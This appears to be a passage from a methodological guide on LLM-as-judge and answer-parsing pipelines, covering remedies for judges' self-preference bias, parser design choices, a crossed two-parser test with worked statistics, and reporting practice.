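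The averaged vectors mostly made the judge vote for GPT-3.5, whether or not that vote was justified. Fine-tuning reversed fewer unjustified votes but was the only method here that would have improved accuracy. Its training data, however, included all three kinds of vote. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors are unstable on correct verdicts.

This trial also lacked a control for judging error. Five of its six researchers later helped develop the substitute-answer control, and they warned that existing remedies might be acting on a judge's uncertainty rather than on self-preference. Steering requires access to the model's internal workings, so evaluators can't use it on models they can reach only through an API.

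Changing the prompt is easier. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five picks decided the result. Across four judges with strong self-preference, the measured bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

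Some of that reduction could come from less consistent verdicts. If the longer prompt made a judge's verdict depend more often on the order of the responses, the measured bias would shrink even if the judge's preferences stayed the same. The judges could still tell very good responses from very bad ones, but this problem wouldn't show up on such easy pairs. The method has no separate control for judging error, and its longer verdicts take more compute to produce.

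Asking the judge to reason before it decides has a mixed record. Chen and colleagues found that it helped, but Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues tested it with the substitute-answer control, which researchers have not done for the other remedies here, and found inconsistent effects. Qwen judges appeared to favour themselves more after reasoning.

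### Changes to the parsing step

An evaluator can often avoid these problems by giving the parser less to decide. The table lists some possible changes. Those marked "Reasoned" are supported by an argument about how the error arises, not by a direct comparison of pipelines with and without the change.

| Change | Error it removes | Error it may add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the question from the extractor | The parser answers the question itself | Failure on replies that depend on the question, such as "the second one" | Reasoned |
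| Withhold the reference answer from the extractor | Credit for a right answer that the response only mentions | An extracted answer too short or too detailed to match | Reasoned |
| Extract first, match separately | Misreadings hidden inside a verdict | Lost context, and a second step that can fail | Reasoned |
| Run patterns first, and a model only when they fail | Many parse failures, at low cost | Wrong matches that no model reviews | Measured |
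| Ask for a fixed answer format | Most parse failures | Lost points for formatting, and sometimes less accurate answers | Measured |
| Tell the matcher not to use its own knowledge | Verdicts based on what the model believes | Worse matching by some models | Measured |

Withholding the question from the extractor is only a partial safeguard. On multiple-choice tests, the extractor still needs the options to match an answer such as "Paris" to its letter, and it may be able to infer the question from the options alone. Molfese and colleagues did not measure how much withholding the question would help.

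Splitting extraction from matching lets the evaluator inspect the extracted answer, but it adds a second step that can go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 96% of the time. The split also shows which step needs work. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, some models lost far more points in matching than in extraction, so a better extractor alone would have helped little. Verga and colleagues found another matching error, in which exact text comparison penalised Command models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style.

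Using a model to read only the answers that the patterns miss takes little compute, especially when the tested models usually follow the format. But it helped only slightly in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. The fallback model also reads a larger share of some tested models' answers than of others'. In *EuroLLM-22B*, for example, a fallback model would have read about three times as large a share of Llama's correct arithmetic answers as of Gemma's. Any favouritism in the fallback would therefore matter more for models that format their answers badly.

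In Molfese and colleagues' study, requiring a fixed format made answers much easier to extract but slightly lowered accuracy. One compromise is to let the model reason freely and then end with a line in a set format, but this works only for models that follow the instruction.

The last row of the table comes from Verga and colleagues, who suspected that GPT-4 was using background knowledge when it only needed to compare two answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its agreement with human readers, measured by kappa, was 0.518 with no examples in the prompt and 0.627 with examples. An instruction not to overthink or worry about wider factual accuracy raised kappa to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse at matching answers, so evaluators need to retest the wording when they change the model.

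Fine-tuning a small extractor, as Yu and colleagues did, is another option, but the result needs the same checks as any other parser.

### A crossed test of two parsers

An evaluator can test a pipeline for ordinary extraction errors and self-preference together:

1. Save every raw response, the prompt that produced it, and whether it reached the length limit.
2. Re-score all the responses with at least two model parsers from different families. At least one tested model should also serve as a parser, so that it reads its own responses.
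3. Draw a random sample from every tested model, including responses that the pipeline marked correct. Hide the model's name and the parsers' output from the human readers, and have them write down the final answer before they see the reference answer.
4. Calculate each parser's hit rate and false credit rate separately for each tested model.
5. Compare the parsers' error rates on the same responses.

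The second step needs no human labels, so it is an easy place to start. If the parsers give nearly the same scores, the choice of parser doesn't determine the ranking, although the parsers could still share an error.

In this invented example of the last step, model P is both a tested model and a parser. Parser Q comes from another family, and model R is a tested model unrelated to P or Q. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each parser marks as correct.

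| Parser | P's wrong answers | R's wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Q | 9% | 5% | 4 points |

Looking only at the first row, P seems to favour itself by 6 points. But Q also credits more of P's wrong answers than R's, perhaps because P often mentions the right answer before settling on a wrong one. Subtracting Q's gap leaves the part that Q doesn't share:

$$(12-6)-(9-5)=2\ \text{points}$$

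If P answers 80% of questions correctly, those 2 points of false credit add only 0.4 points to its score. The evaluator should make the same comparison for correct answers, because P may also be better at reading its own unclear but correct responses. For a strong model, that advantage could affect the score more than false credit does.

Model R should be unrelated to both parsers. If the second set contained Q's answers instead of R's, Q's favouritism towards them would raise the 5% and shrink Q's gap. The 2 points would then combine P's self-preference with Q's.

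The subtraction also assumes that a lenient parser raises every model's rate by the same number of points. P credits 1.2 times as many of R's wrong answers as Q does. If general leniency multiplied every rate by 1.2, P would credit 10.8% of its own wrong answers without self-preference, and only 1.2 points would be left for self-preference to explain.

Pairwise judging needs a somewhat different calculation, because favoring one response counts against the other. *Who Judges Matters* uses a fully crossed design for this case and corrects for quality differences without requiring a reference score for every response.

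### Why 2 points need an interval and a third parser

Suppose the evaluator has 500 wrong answers from each model. P credits 60 of its own answers and Q credits 45 of the same set, with 33 in common, so P's rate is 3 points higher. On R's answers, P credits 30 and Q credits 25, with 18 in common, so P's rate is 1 point higher. The difference between these two gaps is 2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±3.0 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 5.

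Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 1,100 wrong answers from each model, or about 5,500 responses per model at 80% accuracy. To measure the difference, people need to read only the responses on which P and Q give different verdicts, because the rest contribute nothing to it. In the example, those are 58 of the 1,000 wrong answers, plus any correct answers on which the parsers disagree. People still need to read a small random sample to estimate how many answers are wrong and to measure each parser's own error rates.

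Parsing the same answers with more parsers doesn't increase the number of independent observations. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Treating every vote as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair as one observation gave 1.52, below the threshold. Likewise, if an evaluation runs each question five times, the evaluator should calculate the confidence interval by resampling questions rather than individual responses.

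Even a precise 2-point difference doesn't show which parser is unusual. P may favour its own answers, or Q may be unusually strict with P's answers or lenient with R's. A third parser from another family can help separate these cases. If it credits 8% of P's wrong answers and 4% of R's, its gap is 4 points, like Q's, and P looks like the exception. If it credits 11% and 5%, its gap is 6 points, like P's, and Q looks like the exception.

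Even with three parsers, the subtraction can hide part of P's preference, because Q may share that part if its developer trained it on P's output. P may also credit its own wrong answers because it solves the questions again and repeats its mistakes. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the comparison using only questions on which P and R gave the same wrong answer.

### What to disclose

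A report should give the parser's exact version and full prompt, and specify whether the parser sees the question, the options or the reference answer. It should also explain how the pipeline scores a response when the parser returns nothing.

Evaluations need to report a separate parse failure rate for each tested model, as Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) shows. They removed the correct option from mathematics questions and measured how often nine models declined to choose. Qwen3-8B declined in 89.0% of the responses they could score, the second-highest rate, but they could score only 76.9% of its responses. Its rate over all responses could be anywhere from 68%, if it chose an option in every unscored response, to about 92%, if it declined in every one. With the other models' figures unchanged, it would rank eighth at the bottom of that range and first at the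 top. Kim and Jung report the low share of scorable responses and warn readers to take it into account.

Parsing can also fail on the judge's own output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* could not parse 28 verdicts, fewer than 0.1% of the total, and replaced them with random labels. It reports that 21 of the 28 came from one judge, Llama 4 Maverick.

The audit should report how many responses people read from each tested model, how the evaluator chose them, and the hit rate and false credit rate for each model. An overall agreement figure isn't enough, particularly if people mostly read responses that the pipeline had marked wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' study of chatbot websites.

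Finally, the report should give every model's score under a second parser from another model family, preferably next to the main score. If the evaluator also publishes the raw responses, other researchers can re-score them with their own parsers.
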